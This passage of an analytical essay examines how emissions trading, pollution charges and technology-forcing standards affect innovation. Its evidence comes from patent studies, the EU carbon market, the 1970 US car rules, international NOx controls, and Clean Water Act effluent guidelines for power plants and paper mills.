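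Kerr and Newell also found that trading widened the gap in adoption between refineries with low and high compliance costs. The high-cost refineries were more likely to buy credits. This fits Driesen's argument that trading lets the plants with the most expensive problems avoid solving them, though the purpose of trading is also to concentrate the work where it is cheapest.

A charge avoids this problem because plants cannot pay each other to make the cuts. Swift observes that governments have almost never managed to set charges high enough to change behaviour. Sweden is an exception. In 1992 it began charging operators of large boilers 40 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, roughly $5,000 a ton at 1990s exchange rates. American companies with ordinary boilers were spending about $160–630 to cut a ton under their rate limits.

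Sweden could charge this much because it returns the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce. Suppose two plants produce the same amount of energy, but one emits 30 tonnes and the other 50. They pay 1.2 million and 2 million kronor, and each gets back 1.6 million, so the cleaner plant gains 400,000 kronor and the dirtier one loses 400,000. The plants as a group lose almost nothing, but each has a strong reason to cut its emissions.

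Thomas Sterner and Bruno Turnheim found in 2009 that emissions per unit of energy fell substantially under the Swedish charge. Much of the early improvement seems to have come from installing known equipment and tuning boilers better, so the findings are stronger evidence about adoption than about invention. The charge also wasn't compared directly with a rate limit that was equally expensive to meet, so nobody knows how Swedish plants would have responded to one.

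### Patents after trading began

In a 2012 paper on the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide markets, Margaret Taylor, who led the earlier scrubber study, tested the claim that markets encourage invention. According to a summary by Berkeley Lab, where Taylor works, patenting peaked before the governments created the markets, fell once trading began, and reached its lowest levels since national regulation started in 1970. Taylor's slides show that the study covered equipment that cleans the exhaust, ways to remove sulphur before burning the coal, and changes to combustion, so the decline was not limited to scrubbers, which were already a mature technology.

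Popp found that removal rates rose in the 1990s, but the data ended in 1997. In a review of the research, Calel extended the series and found that the removal rate of newly installed scrubbers declined after the surge of installations in the mid-1990s. The later scrubbers may have gone to plants that had less to gain from a high removal rate, but the decline makes it harder to believe that the permit market produced a lasting improvement.

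Swift reached the opposite conclusion, that trading encouraged broader and more continuous innovation than rate limits. They disagree partly because Swift counts coal blending as an innovation, while Calel counts it as adoption, since western coal and the equipment to burn it already existed. Neither definition is obviously wrong, because nobody invented a new device, but engineers learned to do something that most of the industry had thought impractical.

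Patents also miss much of what companies learned under trading. A research manager told Grover that his company rarely saw much worth patenting in its scrubber designs and gained most from doing the work. Blending recipes and boiler settings are probably even less likely than scrubbers to appear in patent records. Patent counts may therefore be biased towards rules that require a dedicated device.

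Some of the most useful knowledge came from outside pollution control. Grover describes Western mining companies using trucks that carried 240 tons or more, and railways adding tracks and running trains of 110 cars. At one southern power company, deep-mined coal cost $65 a ton in the late 1990s. Western coal cost $5 at the mine and another $25 to ship, and was still close to half the price after allowing for its lower heat content. Congress had already deregulated the railways, so these improvements cannot all be credited to the permit market. But a rule that required scrubbers would have given power companies little reason to take advantage of them.

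Trading therefore led companies to use a wider range of existing knowledge, but it probably did not increase invention in pollution-control technology. This conclusion is tentative because Taylor's study, like the scrubber studies, compares different periods, and power companies were building few new coal plants in the 1990s.

### How much low permit prices explain

Defenders of trading usually argue that permits were too cheap to encourage invention. The permit price does affect what an invention is worth. If the plant from the first section had a scrubber that removed 90% of its sulphur dioxide, raising that to 95% would cut another 4,375 tons a year. The improvement would earn $2.6 million a year at $600 a permit, a price in the middle of the early forecasts, but only about $660,000 at $150.

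Even the lower figure is more than the plant would gain under a fixed limit it already met, so low prices don't explain why trading would do worse than a standard at encouraging higher removal rates. They do help explain why suppliers lost interest in scrubbers generally. Under the 1979 rule, a supplier could expect to sell a scrubber to every new coal plant. Under trading, it had to compete with cheap coal, and the low price led many companies to choose the coal. Berkeley Lab notes that cheap permits reduced inventors' expected returns and led to significant cancellations of investments in cleaner technology.

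Judging by the timing, low permit prices probably deepened the decline in patenting but did not start it. Taylor's 2012 study puts the peak before the programmes became law, when nobody knew what permits would cost. However, an earlier study by Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell found another peak in sulphur dioxide filings in 1992, just before the first auction showed that permits would be cheap.

Permits were cheap partly because companies already had cheap ways to cut emissions, which reduced the need for inventions. But lawmakers also set generous caps. Legal Planet's *Will California's Cap and Trade Program Stimulate Innovation* (2012) cites Lesley McAllister, who analysed four major trading programmes and argues that the caps were too high in every one. Swift agrees that both the sulphur dioxide cap and the nitrogen oxide limits were too lenient in retrospect.

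A cap that tightens over time could keep prices higher. California planned to lower its carbon cap by about 2% a year at first and then by 3% a year until 2020. Commenting on Taylor's results, Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* concludes that lawmakers should resist pressure to set caps too high rather than abandon trading.

But a regulator who tightens the cap whenever the permit price falls could bring back the ratchet effect. A reduction schedule that the law fixes in advance avoids this, because no company's invention can change the schedule.

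*Low-carbon innovation induced by emissions trading in China* reports that China's carbon markets had a significant positive effect on innovation at the companies they covered, despite what it describes as low prices and limited trading. This suggests that permits can encourage some invention under these conditions, which makes low prices a less convincing explanation for the American results. The Chinese companies may have responded to the prospect of stricter rules as much as to the price itself.

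### The European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market is a better place to look for invention, because companies had fewer ready-made ways to cut carbon dioxide than sulphur dioxide. The market opened in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants. Only plants above a certain size have to take part, so researchers can compare similar companies where only one owns a plant just large enough to qualify.

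Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used this difference to estimate the market's effect on patents. They found that it increased low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by as much as 10% without reducing their other inventions, and that it had no effect on companies outside the market. Since regulated companies file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, the market increased the total number of these patents by nearly 1%.

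The estimate is based on fairly few patents. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Calel and Dechezleprêtre report that the companies in their sample had filed over 25,000 patents, of which only 2%, about 500, were for low-carbon technologies.

Calel's 2020 study examined both adoption and invention. Calel selected about 900 companies close to the size thresholds from data on 6 million British companies. Half of those selected were in the carbon market. The regulated companies increased their low-carbon patents and research spending by roughly 20–30% compared with the others, which amounts to 100–150 extra patents and £350–450 million of extra research between 2005 and 2012. But they did not reduce their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output any more than the others did.

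Calel describes the estimates as more suggestive than definitive. Few companies file low-carbon patents, and the estimated effect is close to zero in some versions of the analysis. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Calel compared companies with similar earlier exposure to Britain's other climate policies, so the study measured what the carbon market added to those policies. It did not compare trading with technology-based standards. A strict standard for carbon emissions might have produced at least as many patents.

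The European results are almost the reverse of the American ones, in which companies adopted existing methods and invented little. Calel's explanation is that the American markets covered pollutants the government had already regulated for decades, so companies could choose from mature technology. Carbon dioxide was a newer concern, so companies had to develop more of the technology themselves.

If that is right, the order in which governments use these policies matters. The scrubbers that power companies bought under the permit market worked well partly because earlier rules and EPA's research had led to two decades of improvement. Some of the savings that economists credit to trading therefore came from the older standards. The American permit markets would also be a poor test of whether trading encourages invention, as Calel points out, because companies needed few new inventions to meet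 the caps.

The carbon market explains little of the growth in European low-carbon invention. *The effect of carbon price on low carbon innovation* reports that low-carbon technologies' share of patents in the participating countries rose from about 5% in the 1990s to more than 11% in 2011, then fell to 9% by 2018. A rise of nearly 1% in the number of low-carbon patents would increase that share by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so most of the growth must have had other causes, such as energy prices, subsidies for renewable power and public research.

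## Case histories of standards set beyond existing technology

Most technology-based standards require what well-run plants already achieve. A technology-forcing standard sets a limit that no product on the market can meet and gives industry a deadline to find a way. If such standards lead to inventions, some ordinary standards may have had weak results because their limits were too easy, not because limits themselves hold back innovation.

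American law allows technology-forcing. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could impose limits that no available equipment could meet if the state needed them to reach the national air-quality standards, according to Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016). In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, Hart (2018) reviewed the research for policy-makers and concluded that neither optimists nor pessimists about regulation's effect on innovation are always right.

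### The car standards of 1970

Carmakers met their first emission rules, in California in the 1960s, by adjusting their engines, and showed little interest in going further. In 1969 the federal government sued the three big Detroit companies for colluding to suppress emission-control technology. That year Chrysler's director of emission control told fellow engineers that the industry had done its job and that developing the technology for further cuts would cost $10 billion.

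The 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives said the standards "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*.

The carmakers did not meet the original deadlines. Regulators set looser interim limits for 1975 cars, and in 1977 Congress moved the full cut in unburned fuel to 1980 and the full cut in carbon monoxide to 1981. But the interim limits were strict enough that most companies fitted catalytic converters instead of relying on engine adjustments alone. The first converters, in 1975, burned the leftover fuel and carbon monoxide in the exhaust. Three-way converters, which became the usual choice by 1981, also split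 nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen.

The converter also forced changes in fuel and engines. Lead ruins the catalyst, so refineries had to sell unleaded petrol. The three-way version works only if the engine burns its fuel very consistently, which requires sensors and electronic control. Engineers then used the electronics to manage combustion, and by about 1990 they were redesigning the car around a computer, which nobody had planned in 1970. Equitable Growth credits the computers with making cars more reliable as well as cleaner.

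Nitrogen oxides took much longer than the other pollutants.

| Date | Federal nitrogen oxide limit for new cars (grams per mile) |
|---|---|
| 1976, as planned in 1970 | 0.4 |
| 1975, interim limit | 3.1 |
| 1979 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 0.6 |
| 2001, by voluntary agreement | 0.3 |
| 2004, start of phase-in | 0.07 |

The limit did not fall below the original 0.4 until 25 years after the date Congress first chose. Cars eventually emitted far less than the target allowed, so people usually describe the 1970 law as a success. A critic could fairly say that Congress was about right on what the technology could achieve but set the deadline much too early.

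### Patents on emission controls, 1970 to 1998

Lee and colleagues tested whether the law produced inventions. They found that companies made 2,098 successful US patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the mid-1970s, stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s and then rose again.

The study measured strictness by official estimates of what emission-control devices cost. For seven periods, it estimated how closely patents followed those costs, allowing for the total number of car patents. The link was positive and significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two strictest laws, and was stronger in 1970–73. It was weakly negative in 1978–81, after Congress had granted the delay. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded. American firms pulled ahead of foreign ones only in the early 1970s.

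Device cost is a rough measure, though. Lee and colleagues assumed that it stayed level from 1984 until 1994, so rising costs can hardly explain the result for 1990–93. More likely, inventors were preparing for the limits that Congress had just announced. That still supports the argument that strict laws lead to inventions, but the evidence is two bursts of patenting in 29 years, and other events may have contributed to them.

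Lee and colleagues also stress that the car standards let companies choose their method, whereas the 1979 scrubber rule in practice did not. Honda built an engine that burned its fuel more cleanly, Chrysler tried a lean-burning engine, and Ford and General Motors chose different converter designs. EPA had not specified converters, but within a few years nearly every company was using them because they had worked better.

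### Why the threat has to be believable

When a limit is beyond current technology, a company can save money by inventing a way to meet it or by persuading the government to postpone it.

Automakers stood to gain a lot from delay. EPA later estimated that the full 90% cut cost about $746 per car, so a company selling 3 million cars a year would put off more than $2 billion of spending with each year of delay, though buyers would have paid some of that through higher prices. The companies also had good reason to doubt that EPA would impose the penalty for missing the limit if it meant halting their car production.

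Hart argues, citing a 2005 study of the 1970 standards by David Gerard and Lester Lave, that managers invest in new technology more readily when they believe that missing the limit will have serious consequences. The fall in patents after 1975 fits that explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest another, compatible explanation, that the industry had already developed the three-way converter by the mid-1970s and only doubted that it could perfect it in time.

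A technology-forcing standard also has its own version of the ratchet effect. The 1970 target did not depend on what any company had achieved, so an inventor had no reason to fear that its success would tighten the limit. But the first company to meet the limit would have left the others with no case for a delay. The three companies that dominated the market could all see this, which may be why the government suspected collusion. Outsiders had no stake in a delay, which helped. According to Hart, the converter came from Johnson Matthey, a newcomer to the car-parts business.

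Weak enforcement can encourage companies to invent ways to evade a standard. Volkswagen developed software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The effectiveness of a performance standard depends heavily on how well the test measures the result.

### Nitrogen oxides in three countries

The car studies compare different periods in one country. Power plants can be compared across countries, because Japan and West Germany limited nitrogen oxides from coal plants much more strictly than the United States did until the 1990s. *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies* (Popp 2004) gives the limits in common units.

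| Country | Limit for coal plants (milligrams per cubic metre) | Coal units that cleaned nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 616 from 1974, 410 from 1987 | 51 of 87 |
| West Germany | 200 for the largest plants, set in the mid-1980s | 118 of 228 |
| United States | 615–740 for new plants after 1977 | 44 of 1,150 |

American plants could meet their limit with better burners, but plants in the other two countries often needed selective catalytic reduction, which removes 80–90% of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Japan first used it on a coal plant in 1980, and the United States in 1993.

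Yeh, Rubin and colleagues, in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies* (2005), found that patenting followed regulation. They collected 5,071 American patents, including those held by foreign inventors. For exhaust treatment, they divided each country's share of the patents by its share of all American patents, so a score of 2 means that a country's share in this field was twice its overall share. Japan's score surged in 1974–80 and Germany's in 1982–92, while the American score did not rise. Yeh and colleagues say that they cannot assert causality from these data, but they consider the strictness of the rules a major factor.

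Popp counted patents in each country's own patent office and found a similar pattern. German inventors filed 27 applications for exhaust treatment in Germany in 1983 and 149 in 1985, after the government set its strict limit. Applications from foreigners rose only from 12 to 24. Popp concluded that inventors respond to rules at home but not to rules abroad.

The second half of that conclusion is somewhat too strong, because inventors seem to have responded to foreign rules, though only weakly. Total foreign patents in the United States rose around the 1990 Clean Air Act, though German and Japanese ones did not, and Popp thinks a jump in Japanese patents in 1995–96 may have anticipated stricter American rules.

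Popp and Yeh disagree about American patenting. Popp found that domestic patents for exhaust treatment rose from 6 in 1982 to 68 in 1990, while Congress was debating the new Act. The score that Yeh and colleagues used probably explains part of the disagreement. Americans held about 62% of all American patents, so even if they had filed every patent in the field, their score would have been only about 1.6. Japan's could have reached nearly 8. The score is therefore bad at detecting a surge in American patenting, and Popp's counts are better evidence on this point.

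Researchers also disagree about how the technology reached American plants. Yeh and colleagues think American companies licensed mature equipment from Japan and Germany. Popp found that American plants bought mainly from domestic suppliers. An American supplier selling equipment under a Japanese licence would fit both accounts. American inventors did learn from Japan. They were 91% more likely to cite a Japanese exhaust-treatment patent from before 1990 than a comparable American one.

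Foreign rules also made the technology cheaper. Yeh and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the world's capacity cut the cost of building the equipment by 14% and of running it by 42%. The price of the catalyst fell by about 70% between 1987 and 2000. American plants that installed the technology late benefited from what Japanese and German plants had learned at their own expense, and a study of American rules alone would leave out that benefit.

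Besides setting the limit, West Germany paid for research and gave tax breaks for the equipment, with particular support for German-made catalysts, so the limit was not the only influence on invention. Japan was already using technology that could meet the German limit. But German boilers produced exhaust with more sulphur and ash, which made the equipment harder to fit, so engineers still had a lot to invent. To produce inventions, it may therefore be enough that a country's own plants cannot meet a standard with what they have, even if the technology to meet it exists elsewhere.

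### How strict is strict enough?

In a 1985 study of ten regulatory cases, Nicholas Ashford of MIT, with C. Ayers and R. F. Stone, had already argued that a standard's strictness is central to its effect on innovation. The nitrogen oxide evidence supports this, since strictness affected the kind of invention as well as the number. American limits were binding, and inventors responded to them, but mostly with better burners.

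But a very strict limit can also deter firms from inventing, according to a 1993 chapter by the same three researchers, cited by Lee and colleagues. A company that develops a new system may lose out to a competitor's design or find that its own costs too much.

Hart adds that companies must see a promising way to comply. When governments moved to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, manufacturers expected to find substitute chemicals that would work in existing air conditioners, and they invested in the search. If they had seen no such route, they would probably have challenged equally strict rules in court.

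### California's zero-emission cars

In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling cars that produce no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery cars. Hart treats this as a clear case of overreach. The carmakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price, and the state had to scale the rule back. Hart says the rule led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development.

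Lee and colleagues cite the same programme as a success that led to low-emission and zero-emission vehicles and brought a radically different technology to market. The two accounts partly describe different things. California's rules also demanded cleaner petrol cars, which companies could build by improving converters and engine controls, whereas a battery car needed a new drivetrain. A converter is like a scrubber in that it attaches to an otherwise familiar product, while the battery car is closer to the chlorine cells.

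Whether the rule looks successful also depends on the date. In 2000 it looked like a failure. By 2018 Tesla had shown that people would buy an electric car for its style and performance, and a growing number of countries had announced plans to phase out combustion engines. Hart does not credit the 1990 rule with any of this, and these accounts do not show how much it helped Tesla, if at all. The rule may have kept some engineers working on batteries when interest in electric cars was low, or it may have made little difference, since many other customers wanted better batteries.

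The carmakers fought this rule for ten years and got it weakened, which fits poorly with one of Hart's conditions for success. Hart argues that firms innovate when they cannot appeal to a higher authority, and gives California as the example, because environmental rules are popular there and federal law gives the state special standing.

### Which cases people study

Researchers tend to choose cases that left plenty of evidence. The catalytic converter and selective catalytic reduction left thousands of patents and decades of cost data, while a standard that a government quietly loosened before anyone met it leaves a few legal files. The published case histories could therefore be mostly successes even if half of all technology-forcing standards failed.

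Selected cases and broader data can lead to very different conclusions about whether regulation pays for itself. The economist Michael Porter collected examples of companies that gained from strict rules, such as 3M, which had to cut solvent emissions by 90% and switched to water-based coatings. Economists using broader data have generally not found that such gains cover the costs, although Hart thinks many of their studies cover too short a period to detect slow improvements.

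Hart lists twelve conditions that favour innovation, including competition, spare money, a capable regulator and complementary research funding. With that many conditions and few well-studied cases, some combination will explain almost any outcome afterwards, which is another limit of case histories. A better test would list every standard that went beyond existing technology when a government adopted it, then count how many industries met it, how late, and at what cost. Hart's review does not attempt this. The nitrogen oxide studies come closest to a fair test, because they include a country with weak rules and a pollutant that all three countries had to deal with.

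### Carbon capture and "adequately demonstrated"

There is a current dispute over how far ahead of industry EPA may set a limit. In 2024 the agency issued carbon dioxide standards for power plants under section 111 of the Clean Air Act. For coal units that would keep running long term and new gas turbines that run most of the time, it based the limits on equipment that captures 90% of the carbon dioxide for underground storage, with a deadline of the start of 2032. According to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*, EPA expected at the time that the rule would cut the sector's carbon pollution by 75% from its 2005 peak.

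EPA judged that this equipment was "adequately demonstrated", as section 111 requires. Courts have read that phrase generously, but it must place some limit on what EPA can require.

In September 2026 the agency, under a new administration, reversed its judgement. The National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) reports that the agency found 90% capture too expensive and not adequately demonstrated, and the necessary infrastructure unlikely to be ready by 2032. The agency's fact sheet, EPA (2026), estimates savings of up to $310 billion. The agency offers this figure in support of the repeal, and the sheet does not compare it with the $120 billion in health benefits that EPA had forecast for the 2024 rule.

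Infrastructure was less of an obstacle for the car standards. A carmaker could buy a converter and bolt it on, though the car then needed unleaded petrol. A power company can build capture equipment that works and still have nowhere to send the gas. One could therefore think that the equipment has been demonstrated but the deadline has not been shown to be achievable. A regulator who believed that could have kept the limit and moved the date, as Congress did for cars in 1977.

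In 2022 the Supreme Court barred EPA from setting limits by shifting electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. EPA now also argues that a carbon capture requirement that plants cannot practically meet would cause the same shift by forcing them to close. If courts accept this, technology-forcing becomes riskier for the regulator, because a limit that proves too ambitious would be illegal as well as ineffective.

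EPA published the repeal on 17 September 2026, and it takes effect on 16 November unless a court blocks it. Until then the 2024 rule remains in effect, though its capture deadlines are years away. The repeal removes the limits for existing plants and the 90% capture limits for new gas turbines and heavily modified coal units. Other standards remain, including one from 2015 that bases the limit for new coal units on partial capture. Environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington within hours of publication.

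The court may not settle what "adequately demonstrated" means, because EPA rested the repeal mainly on technical findings. Since 2024 judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still give agencies some leeway on such findings. In a separate proposal, EPA argues that section 111 gives it no power to limit power plants' greenhouse gases for the sake of the global climate. The Korea Times' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026) reports that EPA expects to finalize that proposal in 2027. If the courts accepted the agency's argument, no later administration could bring the capture standard back without a new law.

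Whatever the courts decide, the rule has already lost much of its power to force the development of new technology. Since 2015 EPA has issued three sets of carbon rules for existing power plants, and the courts or a later administration have undone each of them or are about to. Suppose an equipment maker in 2024 could spend $100 million on a better capture system and earn $150 million if the rule survived until 2032. The project would make sense only if the rule had more than a two-in-three chance of surviving, and few people who had watched the previous decade would have put the chance that high.

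## Industry histories under the Clean Water Act

Most research on technology-based standards is about air pollution, and there is much less evidence on water. Economists have studied cooling systems and chlorine plants, but the results for both are uncertain. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from audits, court records and the histories of a few industries.

One reason is that water pollution is harder to count. Power plants monitor their sulphur dioxide continuously, but a factory reports only the water pollutants listed in its permit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Water Pollution* (2012) that EPA had data for only about 37% of the 40,500 smaller facilities with permits when it analysed discharges in 2010.

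### How often EPA revises the limits

The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its effluent guidelines every year and revise them if appropriate. The debates in Congress suggest that lawmakers expected the limits to tighten as technology improved. GAO listed the 58 industries with guidelines and the year EPA last revised each industry's.

| Last revision by 2012 (or first issue, if EPA never revised the guideline) | Industries |
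|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 16 |
| 1990–94 | 2 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| 1996–2000 | 3 |
| 2001–12 | 17 |

The first row includes oil refineries, textile mills and metal finishing. The 1995 row probably makes the record look better than it is. EPA first issued all twenty of those guidelines between 1974 and 1978, and changing twenty in a single year looks more like making administrative updates than studying each industry again. GAO did not check what most of the revisions changed, but it did check three from 2012, for paper mills, power plants and oil and gas wells, and none made the limits stricter. As many as 36 of the 58 industries may therefore have had limits dating from the 1980s or earlier.

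How EPA chose which industries' standards to revise explains much of this. It multiplied the pounds of each pollutant by a toxicity weight, added up the results for each industry, and ranked the industries. Only the highest-ranked industries that together made up 95% of the total could go on to closer study. From 2003 to 2010, 35 industries fell below that cutoff in all four rounds.

Because the ranking was relative, one very dirty industry could push others below the cutoff. Power plants accounted for up to 73% of the total in some years. When EPA left them out of the 2010 ranking because it was already revising their limits, the number of industries above the cutoff rose to 21, from between 10 and 13 before.

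The ranking also ignored whether better treatment existed, so EPA could pass over an industry whose pollution ranked low even if a much better treatment method was on the market. EPA had planned in 2002 to consider treatment technology, but decided the next year that the data were too hard to collect. An environmental group sued, and in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not require EPA to consider technology when it screened industries, though the court thought the Act strongly suggested that it should.

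It was reasonable for EPA's small office to start with the most toxic industries. EPA had cut the programme's staff by about 40% after 2002 so it could work on other sources of pollution, such as farm runoff, and a closer study of one industry took three to four years on average. But of the twelve industries it studied closely, EPA chose only three for new or revised limits.

GAO also surveyed the state officials who run water permits. In 36 cases, an official thought that an industry's discharges posed a significant risk and that technology was available to reduce it. In 30 of those, the official wanted EPA to revise the limits. These are opinions about particular industries in particular states, and GAO warns against generalising from them. State officials did raise some specific problems, though, saying that the limits for battery factories covered older types of battery but did not address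 waste water from making lithium ones.

The pace has not obviously improved since 2012. The law requires a new plan every two years for reviewing the guidelines, but EPA's list shows no final plan between August 2015 and January 2021. The latest, *Preliminary Effluent Guidelines Program Plan 16* (2024), focuses on nutrients and on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In June 2026 EPA's website still listed this preliminary plan as the current one.

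Such slow revision should weaken the ratchet effect. In the earlier example, the new method saved the firm 937.5 a year until the regulator tightened the limit, and cost it 1,500 a year after that. At 5% interest, the method is worth having if the tightening is more than about 20 years away. Many firms under the Clean Water Act could have expected to wait that long, so few had much reason to hide a better method. But companies that sell treatment equipment had to wait just as long for new customers.

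### Power plants and their settling ponds

Coal plants produce a lot of ash, and many use water to carry it away. Under limits that EPA last updated in 1982, a plant could send this water to a pond, let the solids sink, and discharge the rest, including dissolved metals such as selenium. Air rules encouraged scrubbers, which added another stream of contaminated wastewater.

By 2015, EPA considered the ponds that power plants used to treat wastewater "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Duncan, 2019). EPA said that better methods were affordable and widely available and that some plants already used them, but many plants still had only ponds. Some of the plants with better equipment may have had stricter permits, because states can add limits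 to protect a particular river. EPA estimated that power plants discharged about 30% of the toxic pollutants from industries it regulated under the Act.

EPA began to study the industry in 2005 and proposed new limits in 2013. Power Magazine's *Evaluating Technologies to Address Proposed Effluent Guidelines* describes joint projects that tested the cost and performance of ways to remove mercury and selenium from scrubber wastewater, when EPA was expected to propose limits in late 2012. As with the cyclone boilers, the prospect of a limit was enough to make the industry look for ways to meet it.

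The final rule came out in November 2015, 33 years after the previous update. EPA chose a reference technology for each kind of wastewater.

| Waste water | Reference technology in the 2015 rule |
|---|---|
| From scrubbers | Chemical treatment, then bacteria that remove metals and nitrates |
| From carrying fly ash, which filters catch in the exhaust | Dry handling |
| From carrying bottom ash, which falls to the furnace floor | Dry handling, or reusing the water in a closed loop |
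| From mercury controls | Dry handling |
| From turning coal into gas | Evaporation |
| Leachate, which seeps out of ash ponds and landfills | Settling ponds |
| "Legacy" waste water | Settling ponds |

Legacy wastewater meant any wastewater listed in the first five rows that a plant produced before its compliance date, which could be as late as the end of 2023. According to an EPA study, the average plant produced more than 2.7 billion gallons of fly ash water in 2008.

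EPA gave several reasons for keeping the ponds. Dry handling could not help with legacy water because the waste was already wet. Plants had mixed different streams, and EPA said it lacked data on how well chemical or biological treatment would work on the mixture. It also worried that a strict limit on old scrubber water would encourage plants to mix that water with other waste, or to empty their ponds before the deadline.

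Environmental groups challenged the limits for legacy water and leachate, and in April 2019 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down both. Judge Duncan compared EPA's choice to Apple launching a new iMac that turned out to be a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. The court found that EPA could not call ponds the best available technology for legacy water after repeatedly saying that they did not work. EPA had argued that leachate was a small share of the industry's pollution, but the court noted that leachate alone would rank as the country's eighteenth-largest source of water pollution, ahead of all coal mining.

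The opinion calls the Act technology-forcing because limits are supposed to tighten as technology improves. But the court was reviewing limits that EPA had decided to reopen. The 2008 ruling suggests that a challenge would have been much harder to win if EPA had left the 1982 limits alone. Revising a limit only partway is therefore legally riskier for EPA than doing nothing, which may help explain why so many limits are old.

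In 2017 EPA postponed the new limits' earliest deadlines for scrubber and bottom ash water by two years, and the same court allowed this in August 2019, according to Justia's *Clean Water Action v. EPA* (2019). EPA revised the rule in 2020, and in May 2024 it issued a much stricter one, which banned any discharge of pollutants from some kinds of waste water and set numerical limits for others.

A new administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. That December, EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2025) extended that rule's deadlines and let plants switch between ways of complying. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by local governments, reports that EPA also promised not to enforce certain limits on scrubber and bottom ash water with deadlines before the end of 2026, if a plant has asked for more time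 and meets other conditions.

The extension left the reference technologies of the 2024 rule in place. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2026), a proposal published in May, would change the one for leachate that escapes into the ground instead of running into a collection system. EPA says that the 2024 rule left out the cost of capturing and pumping the contaminated groundwater, and may not have allowed for closed plants with no revenue to pay for treatment. It estimates that the change would save $446 million to $1.09 billion a year. The proposal would not change the other 2024 limits, though EPA has said it may reconsider those too. So in 2026 the law still required far more than ponds, but the plants had more time to comply and good reason to expect further changes.

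These delays reward companies that wait. If a treatment system costs $50 million and the interest rate is 5%, a company that buys it ten years later saves about $19 million. A supplier that developed a better system after the 2015 rule would have seen its customers' deadlines move three times.

### Paper mills and chlorine

Wood pulp is brown, and mills used to bleach it with chlorine gas. The chlorine reacted with lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, and produced chlorinated compounds that included dioxins, which are highly toxic. In the 1980s researchers found dioxins in fish downstream of American mills. The two main alternatives were to replace the gas with chlorine dioxide, which produces far less dioxin, or to use no chlorine compounds and bleach with oxygen, ozone or hydrogen peroxide.

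In 1998, EPA issued new limits for the industry, known as the Cluster Rule because EPA wrote the air and water limits together so that mills could plan for both at once. For existing mills that make bleached kraft pulp, the main kind used in white paper, EPA based the water limits on replacing all chlorine gas with chlorine dioxide. It considered a stricter option that also removed more lignin with oxygen before bleaching, but judged this too expensive for existing mills and required it only of new ones.

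That judgement depended on cost forecasts. Colburn cites a 2000 review by Winston Harrington and colleagues, which found that official estimates of a rule's cost were more often too high than too low, mainly because they ignored new technology. If that was true here, EPA may have rejected a method that would have become affordable once many mills were buying it. Estimates can also be too low, as EPA's was in 2024 when it left out groundwater pumping.

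The Cluster Rule also gave kraft mills an unusual incentive to volunteer for stricter limits. A mill could choose one of three tiers. Each tier required it to release smaller amounts of chlorinated compounds, and the upper two also required it to produce much less waste water. In return it got more time to comply, up to 16 years for the strictest tier instead of the normal three. This avoided the ratchet effect, because EPA published the tiers in advance and would not change them if a mill did well. But EPA offered only extra time, so the programme was most useful to mills that already planned to rebuild and least useful to those that had just bought new equipment.

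It is less clear that the rule led to the new bleaching methods. In a 2011 paper, David Popp, Tamara Hafner and Nick Johnstone compared patents on these methods with the dates of regulation in several countries. They found that much of the invention came before the rules and attributed it to public pressure, since customers had begun to ask for paper made without chlorine. This is good evidence that the limits did not start the work. But inventors also respond to rules they expect, as the scrubber patents of 1988 suggest, and an outcry over dioxins would have led the industry to expect rules. Patent dates alone therefore cannot show whether inventors were responding to public pressure or to the prospect of regulation.

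*The Power of Incrementalism*, a 1998 article by Vicki Norberg-Bohm and Mark Rossi, describes change in the American industry as a series of modest steps. That fits the economics of a pulp mill, which could use chlorine dioxide in much of its existing bleaching line but would have had to redesign much of the plant to reuse nearly all of its water. EPA based its limits on what existing mills could afford, so the limits suited the modest step. A stricter limit might have produced a bigger change, or the kind of lobbying that followed California's zero-emission rule.

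After 1998 the industry stayed near the top of EPA's rankings. GAO found that paper mills were above the 95% line in all four rounds to 2010. EPA studied the mills again in 2005–06 and identified ways to remove metals from their wastewater, some still in laboratories or pilot projects and some already in use. It took no action, partly because some of the methods suited only particular sites. Most plants have to be able to meet a national limit, so a method that works very well at a few may never become the reference technology.

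### Blocking better methods and failing to reward them

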